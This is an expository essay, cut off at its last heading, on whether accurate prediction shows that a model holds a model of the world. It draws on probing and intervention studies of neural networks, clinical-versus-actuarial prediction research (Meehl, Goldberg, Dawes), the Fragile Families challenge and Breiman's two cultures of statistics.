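# What accurate prediction does and does not show about an internal model of the world

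## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A predictive model is a rule for using what has been observed to guess something that has not, often with a probability attached. Insurers use such models to price annuities, meteorologists use them to forecast rain, and every chatbot is built on one. For a long time, few people thought that an accurate prediction showed how the outcome came about. A table of death rates by age, for example, can be very accurate without containing anything about hearts or tumours. But researchers now often make a stronger claim about neural networks, which are functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a body of data. They say that the best of these networks predict so well because they contain a model of the world.

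Two claims conflict here. One is that predicting data well enough requires representing whatever produces the data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of this view. The usual example is language models, which learn by next-token prediction. They are trained to give high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) argues that a model needs grammar, the meanings of words and a fact of astronomy to favour "sun" as the next word in "The Earth revolves around the ...".

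The rival claim is that accuracy alone shows nothing about what is inside a model. The statistician Leo Breiman raised this worry in 2001, when he described very different models that fit the same data equally well. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, write that a network either captures the causal process that generated its data or manipulates surface patterns correlated with that process. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, observes that when a network succeeds at something hard, people ask how it could do so without understanding, but when the same network fails at something easy, they ask how it could understand anything.

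### Scoring a prediction

A model can reproduce past data perfectly by storing it, so researchers fit a model to training data and score it on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting. Predictive accuracy here means accuracy on held-out data. Even a perfect score on the training data does not show that a model has learned anything general. In a 2017 experiment that Freeborn recounts, large networks learned completely random labels without a single error, while networks of the same design did well on new examples when the labels were real.

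Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the test can reveal only so much. Freeborn also describes a small experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. The training examples fit several rules, including "return the input", and the network learned a different one. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to adopt certain kinds of rule when the data allow several. Testing this network on held-out even numbers would never have exposed its bias.

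Many predictors give probabilities instead of single answers. The log score for such a prediction is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower scores are better. If the true next symbol had probability 1/2, the score is 1 bit; at 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at 1/1,024 it is 10. The score is zero if the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave it a probability of 0. Scores add up over a text, so an average per symbol gives a fair comparison.

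Forecasters also get the best average score by giving their honest probabilities. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads three times in four. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 3/4 averages 0.81 bits a toss, while one who says 1/2 averages 1 bit and one who says 9/10 averages 0.94. Without further information about the individual tosses, nobody can average less than 0.81 bits in the long run, so even the best possible predictor scores above zero.

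This calculation uses only the probabilities and the outcomes, so two predictors that always give the same probabilities get the same score, whatever goes on inside them. To that extent the sceptics are right. Their opponents argue that good predictions can't all come from a stored list, because the list would be too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a table of the right continuation for every possible run of twenty tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network that predicts unseen text well must therefore have learned something much shorter than such a table.

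Freeborn makes the same contrast exact. A hypothesis *H* compresses data *D* only if

L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*),

where L is the length in bits of the shortest description. If *H* assigns probabilities, the second term is simply its log score summed over the data. A memorising system fails the inequality, since its description grows with every example. But a short description need not describe the mechanism, meaning the process in the world that produces the outcome. An image classifier can compress its training data very well by relying on a background that happened to go with the right label.

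### Two ways to predict a sunrise

Suppose a farmer at latitude 40° north has written down the time of every sunrise for twenty years. To predict tomorrow's, she looks up the same date last year. Her neighbour keeps no records and works from a model of the Earth as a sphere that turns once a day on a tilted axis. If one ignores the bending of light in the atmosphere and the width of the sun's disc, that model gives

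cos *H* = −tan *φ* × tan *δ*.

Here *φ* is the latitude, *δ* is the sun's declination (the latitude where it is overhead that day), and *H* is the angle the Earth turns between sunrise and local noon, at 15° an hour. At the June solstice *δ* is 23.4°, so *H* is about 111° and the sun rises at 4:35 by solar time. The farmer's table lists almost the same time. Over a year of held-out mornings, the formula and the table are about equally accurate.

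Then both move to 60° north. The neighbour changes one number and gets a solstice sunrise of 2:45. The table still gives 4:35, an error of an hour and fifty minutes. At 70° north the equation has no solution in late June, which is correct because the sun does not set, but the table still gives a time. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and the conditions in which somebody uses it.

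Some shifts do not reveal whether a method includes the mechanism. At the equinox *δ* is zero and the sun rises at six everywhere between the poles, so if the farmer checked her old table only on that morning, she would find no error. She could also collect tables from fifty towns and interpolate between them, which would get most latitudes right without modeling the Earth's rotation. Her failure at 60° was good evidence that the first table lacked the mechanism, but success with fifty tables would be much weaker evidence that the new method had it.

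### Decodable, used, transferable

Anyone can use the equation to recover the sun's declination for every day of the year from the farmer's table. For example, solving for declination with a latitude of 40° and a sunrise time of 4:35 gives 23.4°. The farmer, however, never computes with the declination when she looks up a date.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The state of a system is the set of facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next, such as the position in a board game. An internal representation is a pattern inside a predictor that varies with some feature of the world. Researchers report three different findings about such patterns, and readers often confuse them.

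A state is decodable if a second, simple model, called a probe, can read it off the network's internal activity. To test this, researchers record the activity on many inputs, fit the probe to part of the record, and check it on the rest. They often report R², the share of the variation in the state that the probe accounts for, which is 1 when the probe's predictions are perfect.

A representation is used if changing it changes the predictions in the way a change in the represented state would. Testing this requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends intervening after any successful probe, by removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

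Transfer is success on new tasks, like the move to 60° north, that depend on the same states or mechanism. Testing for it doesn't require looking inside the network.

A quantity can be decodable from a network's activity without the network using it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activity that carried the energy for one input with the same part from another input, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on that value, its prediction should have shifted with the new energy. The correlation was −0.01, and the replacement had no more effect than a change of the same size in a random direction. The current angle and speed already determine what the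 pendulum does next, so a predictor that has them gains nothing from the energy.

Liao and Cao next fitted a new output to the same frozen network, this time for the highest point of the swing, which does depend on energy. The correlation rose to +0.97. They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity. It seems safer to conclude from this comparison only that the activity held energy in a form that a new output could use, and that the original output did not use it. Null results can also mislead, because a network may store the same quantity along several directions, and overwriting one leaves the copies intact. This is less of a concern for the pendulum result, which held when they overwrote up to sixteen dimensions at once.

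The difference can matter in practice. Liao and Cao also compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut in the training data. A probe read the relevant feature perfectly from all twelve. When the shortcut stopped working, six models fell to an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six stayed at 1.00. The intervention test distinguished the two groups, which the probe could not do. Because Liao and Cao deliberately built the shortcut into the task, the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

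A probe can also miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision network that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions flipped the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activity at those positions, but replacing it no longer affected the answer.

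### Why "understanding" is a further claim

Even if researchers find a representation that a network uses and that carries over to new tasks, no experiment can currently settle whether the network understands its subject, because nobody has agreed on what would count as understanding. Sendhil Mullainathan, a professor of economics and computer science, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that researchers can test whether an algorithm predicts well but still need a test of whether it has understood. "Even defining what understanding means was a challenge," he adds.

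Freeborn's definition of understanding is deliberately modest. A system understands a property of its target to some degree if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's terms to the target, and the system can derive predictions from the model. An athlete who reliably catches a ball meets this definition, whether or not they know any physics.

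Gupta and Pruthi decline to define "understanding", but argue that it takes more than tracking states. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the number is 641, one particular domino never falls. A complete model of the dominoes would predict this and supply a cause, which is that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell. But the explanation a person wants is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that stretching the notion of a world model that far makes it less explanatory and harder to refute. So a network that tracked every domino could meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding how the dominoes move and still miss that the machine tests for primes. The two sides could agree on every measurement of such a network and still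 disagree about what counts as understanding.

### Simulators that share the name

In this dispute, "world model" means an internal representation of a domain's states and of how they change, but the term also names a class of software. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that generate observations and actions together. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora got the label because their clips appear to obey physical laws. Gupta and Pruthi point out that whether the clips obey physical laws is a separate question from whether anything inside the generators tracks states. Simulators get the label because of their intended use.

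Researchers can directly measure how well some of these simulators do that job. For the *WorldOracle* benchmark, Duan, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) recorded 335 episodes in which robots or human hands picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. About 40 per cent of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. The researchers gave each simulator the opening camera image and the recorded movements, had it generate the video that followed, and compared the result with the real footage. In one fruit-picking attempt, the real gripper misses, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

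All seven simulators reproduced the arm or hand better than the objects. Cosmos 3, for instance, scored 89.4 out of 100 for keeping one robot's arm in the right place and 45.4 for the objects the arm handled. This gap makes sense because the simulator receives the arm's commands as input, and the arm's path follows almost directly from them, but it has to predict how contact and grip will affect the objects. In a drawer-pulling example, the arm's motion matched well, but the video left a drawer open that the real robot had closed.

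These scores measure output, so even a high one would not have shown what happens inside the network. A low score is more informative, because a simulator that often misplaces the fruit is not tracking it reliably, however lifelike the picture. The errors also grow with time. On the same robot, GE-Sim 2.0, the best performer, saw its overall score fall from 86.1 over the first ten seconds to 63.4 over two minutes, and the others ended between 26.7 and 35.1. GE-Sim 2.0 had earlier training on a closely related robot, and its lead shrank on a less familiar one.

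## Actuarial formulas against expert judgement

An actuarial formula is a fixed rule that turns records about a case into a prediction. Anyone can read the whole formula, whereas finding out what a neural network represents takes probes and interventions. Psychologists have compared such formulas with trained clinicians, who have theories about why people break down, reoffend or fail their courses, since the first half of the twentieth century. The formulas use only a few weighted numbers about each person.

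Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, compared expert judgement with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only how well each combines information, leaving aside how clinicians gather it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with a case conference, and the mechanical method as an objective procedure such as an equation. A fair comparison gives both methods the same facts about the same people and checks the predictions against what happened. About twenty studies had made the comparison by 1954. Meehl counted one as a win for the clinicians, but Grove and Meehl say it should have been a tie. By their count, the formula did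 at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

### Goldberg's rule

Meehl then collected data on a task that seemed to suit clinicians. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on eleven scales. Clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the overall pattern of the profile, and that adding up scales would miss the difference. Neurosis was the usual term for disorders such as chronic anxiety, in which the patient keeps in touch with reality. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated the profiles of 861 patients whom hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic.

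Lewis Goldberg, who reanalysed the data, found that a sum of five scales did better than the psychologists:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt.

The L scale identifies people who describe themselves as improbably virtuous. The other scales are paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia, an old name for obsessive worry. The average score on each scale is 50. Goldberg's rule, published in 1965, classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more and as neurotic if it is lower. A patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 60 and 65 on the last two has a total of 50 + 70 + 75 − 60 − 65 = 70, and is classified as psychotic. A patient with scores of 50, 55, 60, 75 and 80 has a total of 50 + 55 + 60 − 75 − 80 = 10, and is classified as neurotic.

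In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reports a correlation of .44 between the formula and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was .28 for the typical psychologist and .39 for the best of the twenty-nine. The formula did better than the typical psychologist in six of the seven groups of patients.

The rule contains no theory of psychosis. Someone with an average score on every scale has a total of 50, which the rule classes as psychotic. This did no harm in the study, because every patient had one condition or the other, but the rule would give absurd results in a survey of the general public.

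Goldberg also worked out how much the psychologists' expertise added. For each of them he found the weighted sum of the eleven scales that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without looking at the diagnoses. A judge's correlation with the truth then splits into two parts:

*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ is how well the judge's own weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and *G* is the correlation between the two sums. *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. The second term therefore covers anything valid the judge saw in the pattern that no weighted sum of the scales would capture.

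The averages were *G* = .68, *R*ₑ = .46, *R*ₛ = .77 and *C* = .08, which makes the first term about .24 and the second about .05. If each psychologist's ratings are replaced with those from his own weighted sum, *R*ₛ becomes 1, the first term rises to .31, and the second disappears. The psychologists did see something real in the patterns, but they lost more accuracy by weighing the same scales differently from one patient to the next. When Goldberg averaged all twenty-nine ratings of each patient, which cancels much of that inconsistency, the correlation rose to .35. A weighted sum fitted to the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at .33.

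### Weights fitted to nothing

Goldberg had diagnoses to check his rule against, but Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, showed that a formula can predict well even if nobody uses outcomes to set its weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. An improper sum can predict well with equal or even random weights, provided that each has the right sign.

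His simplest case was admission to Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. The task was to predict how the faculty later rated 111 students, using their scores on a graduate entrance test (the GRE), their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, though only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings. A formula with fitted weights correlated .38 when tested on held-out students, and one that weighted the three predictors equally correlated .48.

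Measures must be on a common scale before they can be weighted equally. Dawes imagines one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If applicants average 700 on the test with a standard deviation of 40, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant is 1.25 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of +0.25. The second is 0.5 below on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of +0.5, and ranks higher. If the test counted double, the first applicant would rank higher, with a total of +1.5 against 0.

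So the weights can decide a particular pair. Over a whole pool of applicants they matter much less. Take two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y, on a common scale, and suppose that the best possible formula is 2X + Y. The correlation between that formula and the plain sum X + Y is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √((2² + 1²)(1² + 1²)) = 3/√10 ≈ .95.

If the best formula correlates .50 with the outcome, equal weights will therefore correlate .47. Even X + 2Y, which has the weights backwards, correlates .80 with the best formula and .40 with the outcome. A wrong sign is far more costly: X − Y manages only .16. When the predictors are positively correlated with each other, as test scores and grades often are, equal weights lose even less. Dawes describes this as a "flat maximum", since moving some way from the best weights hardly lowers the accuracy. (Breiman's later defence of black boxes starts from a similar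 fact, that very different models can be equally accurate.)

That explains why equal weights do nearly as well as the best ones. They can beat fitted weights because fitting to a small sample also fits its accidents. Dawes puts the point at which fitted weights start to win at about 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Most of the comparisons he collected agree with that:

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
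|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of an ellipse | .84 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

With 861 patients and eleven scales, fitting paid off. With 90 students and ten measures, it did not.

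The last row is the most useful for separating accuracy from mechanism because the experimenters invented the mechanism. They computed each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and greyness using the rule *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, which multiplies the features in pairs and adds the products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated .97 with the true values, so it predicted almost perfectly with the wrong form of equation. Doubling all three features would have exposed the error, because the true value would quadruple while the sum would only double.

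People still have to decide what goes into these formulas. Dawes describes a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors examined biopsies, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors presumably used their knowledge of the disease to decide which features to look for, whereas the regression used only the numbers they recorded.

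According to Dawes, the psychologist Robert Holt defended clinicians by suggesting that understanding may matter more than prediction in their work. Dawes replies that understanding should bring at least some ability to predict. Both points seem fair. A therapist's theory might help in choosing a treatment, which these contests did not test, but anyone who cites accurate forecasts as evidence for the theory has to explain why a sum of test scores predicts better.

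### The broken leg

The pattern holds well beyond Goldberg's patients and Dawes's students. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two methods across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two were close in the rest, so the usual advantage is modest, and the case for formulas rests partly on their being cheaper. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, although an interview might be expected to give them the best view of what was going on in the patient. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also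 found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Meehl himself gave the best argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90 per cent estimate. Broken legs are too rare to have a weight in the equation, but anyone who knows how people get to cinemas can see that he will probably stay at home. This is a small distribution shift, and the person who understands the mechanism predicts better, as the farmer's neighbour did at 60° north.

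The broken-leg example works because the fact is beyond doubt and its effect is nearly certain. Clinicians rarely have facts like that. More often, they infer a hidden conflict from a remark and then infer behaviour from the conflict, and either step can be wrong. Whether experts should be allowed to overrule a formula therefore depends on how often they mistake weaker evidence for a fact as conclusive as a broken leg.

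*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Given the same test results, experienced clinicians got 58 per cent right and less experienced ones 63 per cent. When other clinicians also saw the formula's answer and could accept or reject it, the experienced ones got 75 per cent right and the less experienced ones 68 per cent. Seeing the formula's answer helped both groups, but they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

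Some experts do improve on an algorithm by overriding it, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes hand over their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old. That looks like good advice for most of these judges but bad advice for the few who outperformed the algorithm, and a judge can't reliably tell from his own confidence which group he is in.

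### The Fragile Families Challenge

Most of these formulas date from a time when data were scarce and computing was expensive. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested whether modern machine learning, with thousands of facts about each person, would do much better. They used a study that followed several thousand American children from birth, many of them born to unmarried parents. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables on each family, collected up to the child's ninth year, and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the family had suffered material hardship, an eviction, a parent's job loss or a parent's entry into job training. The organisers held back part of the age-fifteen data to score the predictions.

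The score was R², measured against always guessing the training average, so matching that guess scored about 0. One hundred and sixty teams submitted valid entries. The best reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning models were only slightly better than the organisers' simple regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and one measure from age nine closely related to the outcome.

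Teams that used quite different methods also made similar predictions and were wrong about the same families. This looks like Dawes's flat maximum on a larger scale, although here the teams used different kinds of methods, not just different weights.

*The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) distinguishes two sources of error that can limit predictive accuracy. Some error would remain under any method using the available variables, because something that mattered was not measured or had not yet happened. Other error comes from having too few families to learn the right rule. After interviewing forty of the families, Lundberg and colleagues came to expect that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The limit on accuracy varies, though. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*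 (Savcisens et al., 2023) reports that a neural network trained on Denmark's national registers predicted early death better than simpler methods did.

We can't tell from the Fragile Families scores whether any of the complex entries had learned part of the process that leads to an eviction or a bad school report. A model could have done so and still scored poorly if chance events decide most cases. The simple formulas (the four-variable regression, Goldberg's five scales and Dawes's equal weights) don't represent any mechanism, yet they predicted about as well as, or better than, rivals that had more to work with.

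## Breiman's black box: equal accuracy, different mechanisms

Goldberg and Dawes used their weighted sums only for prediction. Statisticians have often fit the same kind of formula and drawn conclusions from its weights about what causes what. Breiman, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked this habit in 2001. He still cared about mechanisms, but he thought that an accurate black box was the better source of information about them.

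### Two goals and two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a box that takes in inputs *x*, such as a patient's test results, and produces a response *y*, such as whether the patient lives. People analyse data on *x* and *y* to predict the response to future inputs, or to gain what Breiman calls information, some account of how nature connects the inputs to the response.

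He then sorts statisticians by what they put in the box. A data model assumes a form for the process, for instance that *y* is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The statistician estimates the weights and checks how well the formula fits. An algorithmic model treats the inside of the box as unknown. The analyst looks for any function that turns *x* into a good guess at *y*, and judges it by its accuracy on held-out data. Neural networks and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, belong to this group. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and 2 per cent in the algorithmic one, without explaining how he had counted. (Peter Norvig later used the same division against Noam Chomsky's view of language.)

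Breiman had come to the minority view through thirteen years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to warn Los Angeles of high ozone twelve hours ahead. Traffic hardly varied from one weekday to the next, so the ozone level depended mostly on the weather. Breiman had seven years of readings on more than 450 meteorological variables. He fitted large regressions to the first five years, added squares and products of the variables, pruned the model, and tested it on the last two years. The model gave too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure.

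The same agency also wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine. A mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments into which a molecule breaks, is cheap to produce, but a trained chemist needs a long time to read one. Breiman had 30,000 spectra from compounds of known structure and set 5,000 aside for testing. The standard methods worked badly because spectra differ in length, so he looked up how chlorine affects a spectrum, turned those effects into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and fitted a decision tree that selected among them. The tree was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When Breiman described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked what the model for the data was.

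There was no such model, but the 1,500 questions contained a good deal of chemistry, so "unknown" is a little strong for what was inside this box. The formula in Dawes's Hodgkin's study had also relied on expert knowledge.

### The Rashomon effect

Breiman objects that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and hold for nature only if the model imitates nature well. He recalls a study of whether a university paid women less. The analyst regressed salary on 25 variables, including gender, and found that gender was statistically significant. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complains that nobody had asked whether salaries were set in anything like the way the equation assumed, though he doesn't say the conclusion was wrong.

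The usual checks on fit don't help much in choosing between models. Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. With more than a few inputs, many different models pass these tests.

In the film *Rashomon*, four witnesses give a court the same facts and very different stories. Breiman named the statistical version after it. The Rashomon effect is that many different equations often reach about the same minimum error. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1 per cent of the best one. Breiman writes out three that might:

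*y* = 2.1 + 3.8*x*₃ − 0.6*x*₈ + 83.2*x*₁₂ − 2.1*x*₁₇ + 3.2*x*₂₇

*y* = −8.9 + 4.6*x*₅ + 0.01*x*₆ + 12.0*x*₁₅ + 17.5*x*₂₁ + 0.2*x*₂₂

*y* = −76.7 + 9.3*x*₂ + 22.0*x*₇ − 13.2*x*₈ + 3.4*x*₁₁ + 7.2*x*₂₈

Only *x*₈ appears in more than one of the three models. Someone who wanted to know which variable to change to move *y* would get three different answers, with no reason from held-out data to prefer any of them. Dawes's flat maximum concerned different weights on the same variables, whereas here the variables themselves differ.

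Algorithmic models can also differ in mechanism while predicting about equally well. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

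### Information from a black box

Breiman did not take this as a reason to stop inferring mechanisms from accurate models altogether. His example was the random forest, a method he had developed himself. A forest contains many decision trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the data, choosing its questions from a few randomly selected variables, and then takes the most common prediction among the trees. Averaging over many competing models makes the result more stable and usually more accurate. On one letter-recognition test, a single tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of cases and a forest 3.4 per cent.

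Nobody can follow how a random forest of a hundred trees arrives at its vote. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and about a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. But he thought it was a mistake to frame the choice as accuracy against interpretability, because the analyst wants accurate information about how inputs and response are related, and a model can supply that without being readable.

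To find out which variables a forest relies on, Breiman took the cases left out of each tree's training, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree again. The forest relies on that variable if the errors rise sharply, and doesn't if they hardly change.

Breiman tried this on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 measurements for each patient. He compared the results with those of logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability.

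| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Calling every patient a survivor | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 alone | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 alone | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

Judged by their weights, variables 7 and 11 were the most important in the full logistic regression, but a regression on just those two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive. In the forest, the most important variables were 12 and 17. Either one alone gave most of the forest's accuracy, and using both was no better because they are highly correlated.

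Breiman concludes that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The hepatitis result shows that a model that predicts poorly can identify the wrong variables as important, and that nobody would have noticed without testing the model's accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the claim. The forest predicted correctly for about eight more of the 155 patients than the full regression did. Logistic regression on variable 12 alone was more accurate than logistic regression on all nineteen variables, and nearly as accurate as a forest using only that variable. Much of the trouble seems to have come from fitting nineteen weights to so few patients, and less from the form of the data model.

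Shuffling a column is an intervention on the forest's input, so it can show that the forest uses that variable, but not that changing the same quantity in a patient would save his life. If variable 12 merely rises and falls with variable 17, treating variable 12 might do nothing. Breiman refers to both variables only by number and doesn't say what they measure.

Breiman's other examples have the same limits. He ran a random forest on lymphoma data with 81 samples and 4,682 genes, far too many variables for an ordinary regression. The forest had a low error rate and gave every gene an importance score. The scores agreed with those from other algorithmic methods, but Breiman reports no comparison with independent knowledge of the disease. Another forest, run on data from liver patients, divided those he describes as severely ill into two groups, one with high results on three blood tests and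 one with low results. He found this interesting but did not check whether the groups meant anything medically.

### Replies from the other culture

The journal printed the paper with comments, including one from David Cox, an Oxford statistician who had invented one of the standard data models that Breiman complained about. Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical method is sometimes best, and suggested short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings as examples. But people often want predictions about conditions quite unlike those in the data. Cox's examples were how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying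 process.

Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and added "I agree." The X-ray question is about an intervention and the epidemic question is about a distribution shift, so Breiman was conceding that held-out accuracy doesn't settle either. He made a similar concession to Bruce Hoadley, who worked at a credit-scoring company and pointed out that a model can do well on a test sample and badly later, because "things do change". Breiman's answer was to collect new data and refit. That works for credit scoring, where new data arrive all the time, but it doesn't help with a policy that nobody has tried.

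Breiman disagreed with Cox about making data models the normal way to work. Genetics and astronomy were producing data sets for which nobody could write down a plausible formula in advance, and he thought statisticians who insisted on one would be left out.

Brad Efron of Stanford wrote that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", even on a second look. A post office only needs a method that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who had studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Efron questioned the importance scores too. He and a colleague had earlier drawn 500 resamples of the same patients and repeated the variable selection on each. Variable 12 or 17 was selected in 60 per cent of the resamples, but variable 19, which had not stood out in the forest's importance scores, was selected in 59 per cent. Breiman admitted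 that "importance" had no satisfactory theoretical definition, but maintained that the more accurate a model was, the more one could trust the variables it identified as important.

Twenty years later, Kass (2021), a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, sided mostly with Cox and Efron in *The Two Cultures*. Held-out testing assumes that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. Kass finds this reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings". He asks for what this report calls transfer, because scientists trust a finding when it holds up across different instruments, laboratories and sometimes species.

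Kass also objects that Breiman read data models as claims about how the data arose, a standard they were never meant to meet. His counterexample is a study of *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym in support of the American constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of the essays. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted how often 165 chosen words appeared, using the essays of known authorship to learn each man's habits. They treated each count as a random draw from a standard probability distribution. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten of the essays and strongly for the other two. As far as anyone can tell, these attributions are right, even though nobody thinks Madison chose his words by drawing them from a distribution.

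Gelman (*Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, 2021) goes further and doubts that there is usually a "data mechanism" to find. He says that when researchers apply a result from one population to another, typically no single process generated the data from both. He agrees with Breiman about the value of large, flexible predictive methods, but thinks Breiman was wrong to dismiss Bayesian statistics, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on the data. A Bayesian can use a model to keep predictions from fitting chance patterns in the sample without believing that the model is true.

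Kass and Gelman make the division between the two cultures look less sharp than Breiman described, since a statistician can treat a data model purely as a tool. The form of a model therefore does not reliably show whether its user is claiming anything about the mechanism.

### When the false model predicts better

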